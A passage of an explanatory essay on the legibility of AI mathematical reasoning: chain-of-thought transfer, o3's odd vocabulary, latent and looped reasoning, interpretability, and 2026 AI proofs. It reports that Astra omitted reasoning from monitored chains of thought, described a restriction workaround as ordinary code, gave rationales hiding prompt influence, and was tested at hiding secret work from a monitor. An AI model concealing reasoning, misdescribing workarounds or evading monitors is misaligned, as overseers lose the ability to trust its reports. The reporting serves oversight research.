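How the model reasoned before training also mattered. It tended to reason clearly after training on the same puzzles where it had reasoned clearly before, with a correlation of 0.62 for SR. On eight puzzles where CIR and SR had both ended near zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 64 explanations by o3-mini before outcome training. CIR then ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1.

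Those eight puzzles, which Yu and colleagues point out lie outside mathematics, included rotating matrices and filling in small sudoku grids. On geometry problems, training instead improved the model on both measures, and the model wrote out slopes and line equations and calculated where the lines met. Mathematics may be a favourable case, because a small model can't easily guess an intersection point without calculating it. But a larger model could do more of the calculation in its activations.

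Even when a model does use its working to find a proof, a reader who understands every line may still misjudge which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) defined a step's importance as the change in expected reward from including it, estimated by repeated sampling, and found that the text of a step only partially revealed its importance.

### Can a weaker model follow the working?

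Roytburg and colleagues used small language models as readers. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, GPQA science questions and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They showed a weaker model the beginning of a correct solution, let it continue, and checked whether it reached the right answer, then repeated this with longer and longer portions of the solution. The "first-order transfer utility" of the model that wrote the solutions is the weaker models' accuracy, averaged over all these lengths.

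They also measured how evenly the useful information was spread through each solution. If a solution states the answer in its first line, a weaker model will succeed at every stopping point without learning how to solve the problem. This measure gives such a solution a low score.

According to the paper's summary, the most accurate and most efficient models ranked lowest for transfer. Across all models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and transfer was −0.39, a tendency with many exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B fits the pattern, with the highest accuracy (81%) and eleventh place out of 12 for transfer. But Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for the next-highest accuracy if the smaller version of GPT-OSS is excluded, ranked first and third for transfer. Magistral Small ranked last, with an accuracy of 62%.

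Compression seems to explain the ranking better than strange language does. GPT-OSS-120B repeats itself less than the other models, while Kimi K2 Thinking and R1 write long solutions with a lot of repetition and backtracking. Length does not explain the whole ranking, because most of the order remained after a statistical correction for it. R1 ranked third, and models with as few as one billion parameters could use its working, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it normally writes gibberish.

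On mathematics, the solutions that helped weaker models were also easier for them to check. Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to identify wrong solutions and scored them with F1, which is 1 for a perfect checker and falls with missed errors or false alarms. When a larger model had planted the errors, the average F1 was 0.93 for Kimi K2 Thinking's solutions and 0.83 for GPT-OSS-120B's. For the two models' own errors, it was 0.80 for Kimi and 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B. The advantage was weaker on the LSAT puzzles, and on GPQA it disappeared after a correction for length. Checking a science answer often requires facts that a small model doesn't know, even if the solution uses them clearly.

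Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that text that suits a small model may not suit a person. A mathematician could fill in a step that defeats a small model, but might lose patience with 4,000 tokens of false starts. The test also relies on competition problems having short answers that a computer can compare. Applying it to research proofs would require a different way to decide whether the reader had succeeded.

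### The dialect of OpenAI's models

The strangest well-documented reasoning comes from o3. Besides writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", it often uses words such as "overshadow", "marinade" and "parted" in its chains of thought where they have no obvious meaning. One commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* cites a study in which "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. These words were more common on GPQA questions than in tests for scheming, so they are not just a reaction to questions about deception.

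The post's author had suspected that researchers were picking out the one weird sample in a thousand to publish, but withdrew that claim after seeing the word counts. Some full transcripts are public, and the researchers published randomly chosen examples alongside the striking ones. But the word counts come from science questions and safety tests, so they don't show whether the odd words in a mathematical argument would be scattered through an otherwise readable derivation or replace important parts of it.

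Later OpenAI models show some of the same habits. The commenter who cited the word counts notes that published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still contain "marinade" and "illusions", but that two samples from GPT-5.2 have none of o3's odd vocabulary. Apollo found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, up from 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentence around them. DeepSeek's V3.2 similarly writes 至少, Chinese for "at least", in the middle of an English deduction. A bilingual reader would have little trouble with this mixing in either model, but GPT-5.3-Codex used foreign words more often when it was stuck in a repetitive loop.

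Some finished proofs are terse too, not just chains of thought. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and the company published the proofs. Many of their sentences lack articles or verbs, but former Olympiad medallists were able to grade them.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra contains more recent samples, though OpenAI produced them with an instruction to alternate upper and lower case, so they are not typical. The question concerns particles that decay on their way to a detector. One third of them arrive if their Lorentz factor, which grows as they approach the speed of light, is about 20. What factor would let two thirds arrive? GPT-5.6 Sol's notes end like this:

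```
20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2→(A)
```

Someone who knows the physics can reconstruct the argument. A particle's chance of surviving a distance *R* is exp(−*R*/*x*), where *x* is the average distance it travels before it decays. To raise that chance from one third to two thirds, *x* has to increase by a factor of ln 3/ln(3/2), or about 2.71. At these speeds *x* is nearly proportional to the Lorentz factor, so multiplying 20 by 2.71 is accurate enough to pick the right option. Astra wrote out the formula and got a more exact 54.13. Its notes, which begin with "SuRvIvAl PrObAbIlItY", look stranger than Sol's but explain more of the argument.

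OpenAI's main concern about Astra is that it often leaves reasoning out of its chain of thought. In the company's monitorability tests, a second model reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol for most reasoning lengths, mostly because it wrote shorter chains of thought that omitted or weakened the relevant evidence. It also left the chain of thought empty or almost empty more often. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

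In a few of the tests, the wording of Astra's reasoning was also a problem, because it was readable but did not accurately reflect what the model did or why. When Astra got around a restriction in an impossible coding task, it often described the workaround as ordinary modular code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the restriction. In one set of health questions, something in the prompt influenced Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that appeared independent of that influence.

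The test suite includes mathematical tasks. In one kind, the problem can be solved only with certain theorems, and the second model has to work out which steps Astra took. But OpenAI explains in detail only the differences on coding, health and computer-use tasks. These show that a leading model in 2026 reveals less of its reasoning than its predecessor, but not how much it would reveal while working on a hard theorem.

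### Shorthand, by-product or readable with effort?

The word counts settled whether o3's odd vocabulary was common, but not why it arose. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, one commenter argues that words will drift from their usual meanings under outcome training unless developers intervene. The commenter expects familiar words used in new senses rather than an alien language. On this view, much of o3's strange text helps it reason, although the endless repetition does not.

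nostalgebraist replies that o3 is the outlier. Reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families is much closer to ordinary English, and some of those models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. If drifting words were a natural result of that training, they should have become common elsewhere. The post's author likewise regards o3's repetition as a weakness or a bug, which better training would remove while also improving performance.

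The drift theory could still be right, because other developers may have trained their models to write readable reasoning, directly or by accident, and outsiders often can't rule this out. But nostalgebraist objects that this makes the theory very hard to test, since illegible reasoning counts in its favour and legible reasoning counts as a sign of intervention. In the one intervention on o3 that outsiders know something about, OpenAI fine-tuned the model's chain of thought during safety training, and the repetition unexpectedly got worse.

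R1-Zero provides some evidence against each side. DeepSeek reported readability problems in the model and then fine-tuned R1 on clearer examples. That supports the view that outcome training can damage readability. But R1-Zero's illegibility score in Jose's study was only slightly higher than R1's, and nostalgebraist finds even R1-Zero much easier to read than o3. A bad host inflated R1's score, so we can't tell from comparing the two scores how much the clearer examples helped.

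The post itself argues that most reasoning that seems unintelligible, including V3.2's clipped notes, is human shorthand that readers have not made the effort to understand. It also argues that models could write much more densely without leaving English, since a good George Orwell essay carries far more information per sentence than a typical chain of thought and is still a pleasure to read.

This is persuasive for V3.2, whose abbreviations and mistakes have recognisable human sources. It is less persuasive for o3, because no human style of note-taking accounts for "disclaim disclaim synergy". Another commenter points out that text can technically be English and still be very hard to understand.

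The evidence suggests that the strange text has different explanations in different models. R1's worst text was probably damaged by a faulty host, V3.2's is mostly readable shorthand, and o3's combines useless repetition with words that may have acquired new meanings. One commenter suggests testing whether o3's words have new meanings by training a model to translate such reasoning into ordinary prose. If the translations helped other models solve problems as much as the originals helped o3, that would show that the strange words carried content people could recover.

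## Can a model work through mathematics without writing words?

Even o3's strangest notes are text, so people can try to translate them. In neuralese in the strict sense, the intermediate steps exist only as vectors inside the model, so there is no text to translate. A small experimental model can solve school word problems this way almost as accurately as when it writes out its steps, and at least one commercial model can solve some competition problems with no written working. Research proofs are far longer than anything in these tests.

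### What gets lost between tokens

A language model picks each token by multiplying its last vector, the final hidden state, by a large matrix that gives every possible token a score. It then looks up the chosen token's input vector and starts again from the first layer. Suppose a model choosing a proof method gives "induction" a probability of 60% and "contradiction" 40%. If it picks "induction", the first layer receives the same input vector as it would have at 99%. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that a written chain of thought reduces every intermediate step to chosen tokens in this way.

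A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many.

The usable amount is far smaller, because changing the last few bits of a number in the vector usually makes no difference to what the model does next, many of the numbers vary together, and the layers that receive the vector respond only to patterns they have learned. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore compares the 17 bits in a token with *d* × *B*, where *d* is the number of entries in the vector and *B* is the effective number of bits in each. Even if *B* were only 0.1, a vector of 4,096 entries would carry about 410 bits, or about as much as 25 tokens. It would carry the same amount as one token if *B* were about 0.004.

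The comparison also overstates what an ordinary model loses. The model stores vectors from every layer for each token and can use them when it processes later tokens. But each layer can use only what the layers below it produced, so if a useful result first appears in layer 90, layer 10 can't use it until the model writes it down.

### Coconut

Researchers at Meta and the University of California San Diego built Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", the best-known system that reasons without writing words. After reading the question, the model feeds its final hidden state directly back in as the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) call each of these vectors a continuous thought in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The model produces a fixed number of them, then goes back to writing words.

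A model trained on text has never had to use its own final hidden states as input, so Hao and colleagues introduced them gradually. Suppose a training example has a question, three written steps and an answer. The model first learns from the full text. In the next stage, one or more continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model has to predict the other two steps and the answer. Later stages replace the second step and then the third, until the model has to predict only the answer. Training scores the model only on the remaining text, so the thoughts have to help predict that text but don't have to reproduce the deleted steps. The model may therefore store something quite different from what a person would have written.

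Training a model to reason in continuous thoughts is slow because each thought depends on the one before it. A solution with *n* thoughts needs *n* + 1 passes through the network, one after another. With a written solution, every token is known in advance, so a model can learn from all of them in parallel.

Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on logic puzzles that require a search through a network of facts. For example, suppose every A is both a B and a C, every B is a D, and every C is an E. Is every A an E or an F? A written solution that begins "every A is a B" has already taken the wrong branch. After a wrong turn, GPT-2 trained on written steps often invented a link that was not in the facts, or followed real links to a category the question hadn't asked about. A continuous thought can represent B and C at once, and the model can drop B when it leads nowhere,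 a strategy called breadth-first search. Coconut was more accurate than written reasoning on these puzzles, and its accuracy rose as continuous thoughts replaced more of the written steps.

To see what Coconut's vectors contained, researchers forced the model to return to words partway through its reasoning and looked at the steps it wrote. They concluded that it was keeping several lines of reasoning open. *The Weight of Silence*, which studied a similar system on chess, disputes the common view that the model uses such vectors as a scratchpad, and argues that the trained weights matter more. If that also holds for Coconut, the gradual training may have made the model better at the puzzles without the vectors contributing much.

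The results on mathematics were weaker. Hao and colleagues report that continuous thoughts improved accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, but they claim to have beaten written reasoning only on logic.

### Looped models

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends each vector through the same layers more than once before it picks a token. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that runs through its 22 layers twice, so each token gets 44 layers of computation. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a looped model developed at ByteDance and several universities. One version of Ouro runs through 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. A second pass can help because layer 10 can then use a result that appeared in layer 20 on the first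 pass.

Looping saves memory because the model stores fewer weights, but running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different ones. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because more passes brought little improvement, slowed training and made it less stable. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) also describes the gains from extra loops as unreliable.

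Looping seems to help more with mathematics than with simpler tasks. Raschka describes a 2025 model with 3.5 billion parameters, whose developers varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose it later. The model stopped improving after about eight loops on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, but continued to improve with more loops on GSM8K, a mathematics test. In another experiment, looping improved performance on multi-step mathematics problems but barely changed how many facts a model could memorise. Researchers who gave looped and ordinary models roughly equal computation and memory estimated that the looped ones needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well, a useful reduction but much too small for looping to replace written reasoning.

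Looped models still write a token after the last loop, so they can produce an ordinary chain of thought. To compare them with Coconut, researchers use "opaque serial depth", the number of operations between interpretable points. *13 Arguments* counts operations the same way for its threshold of 10,000. Redwood Research proposes counting text as interpretable only if it comes from a part of the system that started from pretraining, because parts that learned to communicate from scratch might use a private code. The table gives rough values for a hypothetical 100-layer model that takes 50 steps to solve a problem.

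| Design | What one step passes to the next | Longest run of layers without text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | a token | 100 |
| Looped twice | a token | 200 |
| Coconut | a vector | about 5,000 |

More steps make no difference in the first two rows, because the model writes a token after each one. In the third row, each extra step adds 100 layers, so a system like Coconut could pass that threshold just by working on a problem for longer.

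Some designs fall between these two. Raschka describes one from August 2026 that writes a token but also passes the final hidden state to the next step. A person could read the text, but other information would also return to the first layer. A one-billion-parameter model with this design solved competition problems with shorter written reasoning and no loss of accuracy, but the reasoning was no longer shorter after researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

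### Catching up with written reasoning

Coconut's successors mostly give the vectors more guidance during training. CODI trains a model to answer using vectors while matching some hidden states of a teacher that writes out its steps, as *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains. During training, SIM-CoT adds a second network that has to turn each vector back into the written step it replaced.

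Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that latent methods, which reason in vectors instead of words, matched written reasoning on models the size of GPT-2. Above a billion parameters, none of them matched it on mathematics, and they fell further behind as models grew. Fan and colleagues attribute this to weak guidance of the vectors, which can drift away from meaningful computation and destabilise training. They also note that producing vectors one at a time is still slow.

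Their own system, LOTUS, combines looping with much closer guidance. It places a fixed number of blank slots after the question, grouped into blocks, with one block for each expected step of the solution. The model fills all the slots with vectors at once, then refines them together over several loops. During training, it minimises

> answer error + λ × step error

The step error measures how badly the vectors predict the tokens of a written solution when the model decodes each slot separately, and λ sets how much this error counts. After training, the model writes the answer directly from the vectors without decoding the slots.

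Fan and colleagues tested LOTUS on a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters. LOTUS came within one percentage point of written reasoning on GSM8K and did better on average on other sets of mathematics problems. Its reasoning was 2.5 times as fast as reasoning written in compact equations and 6.9 times as fast as reasoning written in sentences. Fan and colleagues know of no earlier latent method that had closed the gap with written reasoning at this size.

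LOTUS was trained on written solutions, and its designers gave it enough blocks to cover the steps in nearly all of them. Researchers working on an open problem have no written solution to learn from and can't know in advance how many steps they will need. LOTUS shows that a model can carry out familiar kinds of steps without writing them down, but it doesn't show that a model can discover new kinds that way.

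In theory, latent reasoning could have a larger advantage on some problems. Fan and colleagues cite a proof that a looped model with blank slots can tell whether two points in a network are connected using a number of loops that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. It can do this by finding every pair of points joined by a path of up to two links, then combining those paths to cover four links, then eight. Ten rounds cover paths of up to 1,024 links, which a step-by-step search would have to follow one link at a time. Checking whether one statement follows from another through a chain of known implications is a problem of this kind. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist. Fan and colleagues note that in practice such models often fail on unfamiliar problems unless their training includes guidance on the intermediate steps.

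An outcome reward would be a natural way to train a model without written solutions, but it helps only if attempts at the same problem differ. When a model writes its reasoning, attempts differ because it picks tokens at random. Coconut-style vectors have no randomness, as *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) makes clear, so every attempt at a question would contain the same latent working. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) studies an alternative in which the model draws its latent thoughts from a probability distribution, so two attempts can differ before the model writes anything.

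### Competition problems without written working

Every language model does some latent reasoning, because it computes each token through many layers. Evaluators can measure how much by making a model answer immediately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this with mathematics competition problems. It estimated each model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reports a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

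AISI warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score. AISI also had limited time for testing. The increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is still large. Before Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had found that this kind of time horizon was doubling roughly once a year, and that most progress since GPT-4 had come from written reasoning. At one doubling a year, an increase of this size would take about three years. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different problems.

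Models still leave a written trace when they work on harder problems. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary programming jobs and told it to secretly solve a mathematics problem while doing them, hiding the numerical answer in its code. The company chose problems that Astra normally needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a second model that saw both its chain of thought and its actions detected the secret work every time. Proving a major theorem takes far more work than solving these problems, so most of the reasoning is probably still written out, even if many of the smaller steps aren't.

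### What researchers can recover

The simplest way to read a latent vector is to pass it through the matrix that the model uses to pick tokens and see which tokens score highest. Fan and colleagues recovered most of the tokens in the reference solutions this way on LOTUS, and the vectors also gave some weight to valid steps that were missing from the training data. Given 2 × (3 + 4), for example, such a model might favour 7 as the intermediate result but give some weight to 6 and 8, the products from multiplying out the bracket.

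LOTUS is easy to read because its designers trained it to be. Coconut's training has no error term for the reasoning steps, so nothing makes its vectors correspond to words. Even with LOTUS, the decoded words may leave out something important, since the model writes its answer from the full vectors.

Another approach, called probing, trains a small separate model to predict some fact from the vectors. In one experiment that Hao and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model questions that required two steps and recovered the result of the first step from its hidden states. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that hidden states can indicate whether an answer will be correct before the model has written out the relevant reasoning. Some models can then stop early and lose little or no accuracy. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present,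 not that the model uses it.

To find out whether the model uses the information a vector seems to represent, researchers have to change the vector and see if the answer changes as expected. If a vector seems to represent 7 in the calculation above, replacing it with one that represents 8 should change the final answer from 14 to 16. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* combines probing with such tests. The title of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a causal analysis of Coconut and CODI, refers to the risk of skipping them.

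Anthropic has been developing ways to read the vectors of full-sized commercial models. In July 2026 it introduced the J-lens, a technique based on patterns in a subset of Claude's internal computations. Bergmann (2026) explains in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* that Anthropic arrived at the technique through an analogy with a theory of conscious thought, and that many people misread this analogy as a claim that Claude is conscious.

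### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Tracing circuits is more ambitious than reading single vectors because it aims to follow a calculation from input to output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built an approximate copy of the model from components that respond to recognisable patterns, such as "a number ending in 6", and traced which components influenced which others. They then suppressed some of these patterns in the real model to check that its output changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

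When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two methods in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other used only the last digits and retrieved the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers also asked Claude how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but the researchers found no sign of it in Claude's calculation. Claude probably learned to explain addition from human explanations, and learned to do addition separately, through training to predict the right token.

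In the terms used earlier, Claude's explanation was legible and correct but not faithful. It also proves that 36 + 59 = 95. A mathematician who only wants to verify the answer can check the carrying and ignore the two routes, but the explanation would mislead one who wants to learn the model's method.

Claude gave its explanation only after it had the answer. A written chain of thought may be less misleading, because the model produces it before the answer and can use each step in the next. But if models do more of their mathematics before writing anything, more of their stated reasoning may be valid argument that had little to do with how they found the result. Circuit tracing can't yet check this routinely. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were much simpler than a proof.

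### What leading laboratories use

ByteDance has published a looped model, Ouro, but OpenAI is still only rumoured to use looping in the models behind its mathematical results. Hashim notes that the original report about Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, relied on one anonymous source. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the claim. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning readable.

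Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, but he notes that Pachocki's statement about its depth would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4. He attributes most of Astra's improvement to better training and data. A looped Astra would still write a token after each set of loops, and nothing in these reports suggests that it passes vectors from one step to the next as Coconut does.

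Looping may not explain why Astra can do so much without writing, either. OpenAI found that this ability increased along with Astra's control over what appears in its chain of thought, and it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the increase in control. Several experts Kahn quotes were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

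The rumour matters for mathematics because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model helped solve long-standing open problems. The reports concern only OpenAI, so they do not show whether Google's or Anthropic's mathematics systems use latent reasoning.

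## What did mathematicians find in the AI proofs of 2026?

Outsiders can't inspect how the leading systems reason, but they can read the proofs that companies publish. The biggest releases of autumn 2026 were a 166-page paper about fluids, a collection of more than 700 documents, and 17 million lines of Lean code with no paper. Mathematicians soon trusted the fluids paper's result and the Lean code because computers had checked them, but at first they learned little from either. They complain mostly about poor explanation and rarely about strange language.

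### The Navier–Stokes paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a singularity can form even if the fluid starts at rest, the force on it is smooth, and the fluid's energy stays finite.

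One way to see the difficulty is to solve the equations for the force *f*:

> *f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* − *ν*Δ*u*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure and *ν* its viscosity. The four terms are the change in velocity at a fixed point, the momentum the fluid carries with it, the pressure gradient, and the friction between neighbouring parts of the fluid. Anyone can invent a flow that blows up and use this formula to calculate the force it would need, but the force will usually blow up too. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti. Its terms become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

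According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the AI system relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built singular flows by adding up infinitely many smooth layers, but the total force was not smooth enough to meet the prize conditions. Smooth waves can also add up to something that isn't smooth. In the sum of sin(4ⁿ*x*)/2ⁿ for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each wave is half as high as the one before but twice as steep, and the total has no well-defined slope anywhere. Dividing by 2 to the power *n*² instead makes the waves shrink fast enough for the total to be smooth. The layers in a fluid can't simply shrink like this, because the speed has to grow. Experts who already knew the strategy would therefore want to know how the new proof keeps the force smooth.

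OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company obtained the proof. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay problems, OpenAI set groups of agents running on an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others looked for a counterexample. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

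The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version. To solve the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, reading all of it at 250 words a minute without a break would take more than 700 years. The agents generated about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so unless the messages were extraordinarily long, most of the text must have been their own reasoning, code and drafts.

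OpenAI published the paper and the Lean code three days after the agents found the proof. If a page of the paper is about 1,000 tokens, readers got one token for every 800,000 the agents wrote.

Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof but had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). James Maynard of the University of Oxford had found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans". He complained that it doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or explain how an idea in one place contributes to another. A reader of such a proof might spend a day checking a standard estimate before discovering that the new idea is elsewhere.

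These are early reactions from a few people, some of whom had other reasons to be unhappy with OpenAI. Maynard had signed a declaration by 25 Fields medallists criticising how AI companies approach mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who called the paper "terribly written", had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of knowing more about their work than it admitted, and OpenAI denied using the pair's prompts or proofs. But Gómez-Serrano's criticism is specific, and he thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting.

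Buckmaster criticised his own side's writing just as harshly. By 22 August, he and Alpöge had a Lean-checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth force acting on the fluid. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version Alpöge sent him the most horrendous proof he had ever read. They were still rewriting it when word of their progress reached OpenAI, so they released three papers early. Buckmaster apologised that one of them was "AI slop". He told NPR that his results were not well written either, but that at least the introduction contained all the key ideas. Gómez-Serrano had found no such guide to the key ideas in OpenAI's paper.

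Something similar had happened in August, when Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. This means that the sphere can be covered with maps that label each point with three complex numbers and fit together smoothly in the sense of complex analysis. The question had been open since 1947. Kakaes reported in *Transformation* that Alpöge had written the paper, which was almost 100 pages long, with Claude, and that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid thought it so badly written that it would take a while to check. Alpöge agreed and took the blame. Within about three weeks, Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago had written a note streamlining the argument and had done enough of the calculations himself to believe it. Engel didn't have to find a new proof to make the argument easier to follow, so much of the difficulty came from the write-up.

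### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October, OpenAI put hundreds of AI-generated results in a public GitHub repository. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts and describes each as solving a well-known open problem. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* counts 377 results, which suggests that many had more than one manuscript. At least one theorem had two different proofs. Almost all the results came from a simple prompt to a model, whereas some other proofs took months of back-and-forth between a mathematician and an AI system.

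Only a minority of the documents came with Lean proofs; *What even is mathematical output?* (Roberts, 2026) describes the formalisations as "far fewer" than the documents. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) downloaded all the formalisations and checked that they were internally consistent, but says he didn't understand any. Such a check doesn't establish that a formal theorem means what the accompanying paper claims. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has set out four tests for AI-generated Lean proofs, but *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Buzzard noted in November that nobody had yet run them on many of the October results. For documents without a Lean version, mathematicians have to read the argument or ask another AI system to check it.

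Specialists could concentrate on the one famous theorem in the Navier–Stokes paper, but nobody could read 700 manuscripts closely, and it was hard to know which deserved the effort. Roberts, who looked through the list, found that people reacted very differently. Some searched the documents for ideas or tried to improve the results, and a bound on the complexity of a multiplication algorithm fell quickly. Some wanted to use AI to work out whose earlier ideas the proofs had used and whether the documents credited them. Others refused to read any of the documents because they didn't want to give OpenAI free publicity or free feedback for training its models.

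The falling bound shows that at least one document was useful, but it doesn't show that people understood the proof. An AI system can improve another system's bound without anyone following either argument.

The evidence of understanding is better for one of the most important results, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that every zero, apart from the trivial ones at negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the real parts all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Mathematicians already knew that every real part is less than 1, but had not ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

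Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked the argument by 19 October, and contrasts it with other recent AI proofs. That took less than two weeks, so an AI proof from a mass release can become understandable quite quickly. But this theorem, whose implications one mathematician called "staggering", was important enough to attract leading number theorists, and most of the other results will probably get much less of their attention.

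### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had found it with Claude and published only Lean code and a four-page announcement. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It has 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the proof is correct.

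In his announcement, Alpöge does convey one central idea by describing the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis by counting the solutions of equations over finite number systems. It builds an auxiliary function that vanishes several times over at every solution. For example, a nonzero polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 roots, counted with multiplicity, so if it has at least a triple root at every solution of some equation, that equation has at most four solutions. A higher multiplicity would lower this limit.

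A polynomial has a repeated root where both it and its derivative are zero. Whole numbers have no derivative, so number theorists had no obvious way to get multiplicity when working with the primes. Alpöge and Claude used a chain of theta lifts in place of the derivative. A theta lift converts one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry, and each lift acts like one more order of vanishing. For a sum over primes and their powers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, or 1,000 if *X* is a million. Alpöge expected this detail alone to astonish other mathematicians.

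According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the chains of lifts lead to an upper bound on certain weighted sums over primes. A zero with real part above 1/2 would eventually push such a sum past its bound, so no such zero can exist. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2. A zero with real part 0.3 would therefore have a mirror image with real part 0.7, which the bound rules out, so every nontrivial zero must be on the line. The steps after the bound are short and fairly standard, and almost all the difficulty lies in proving the bound.

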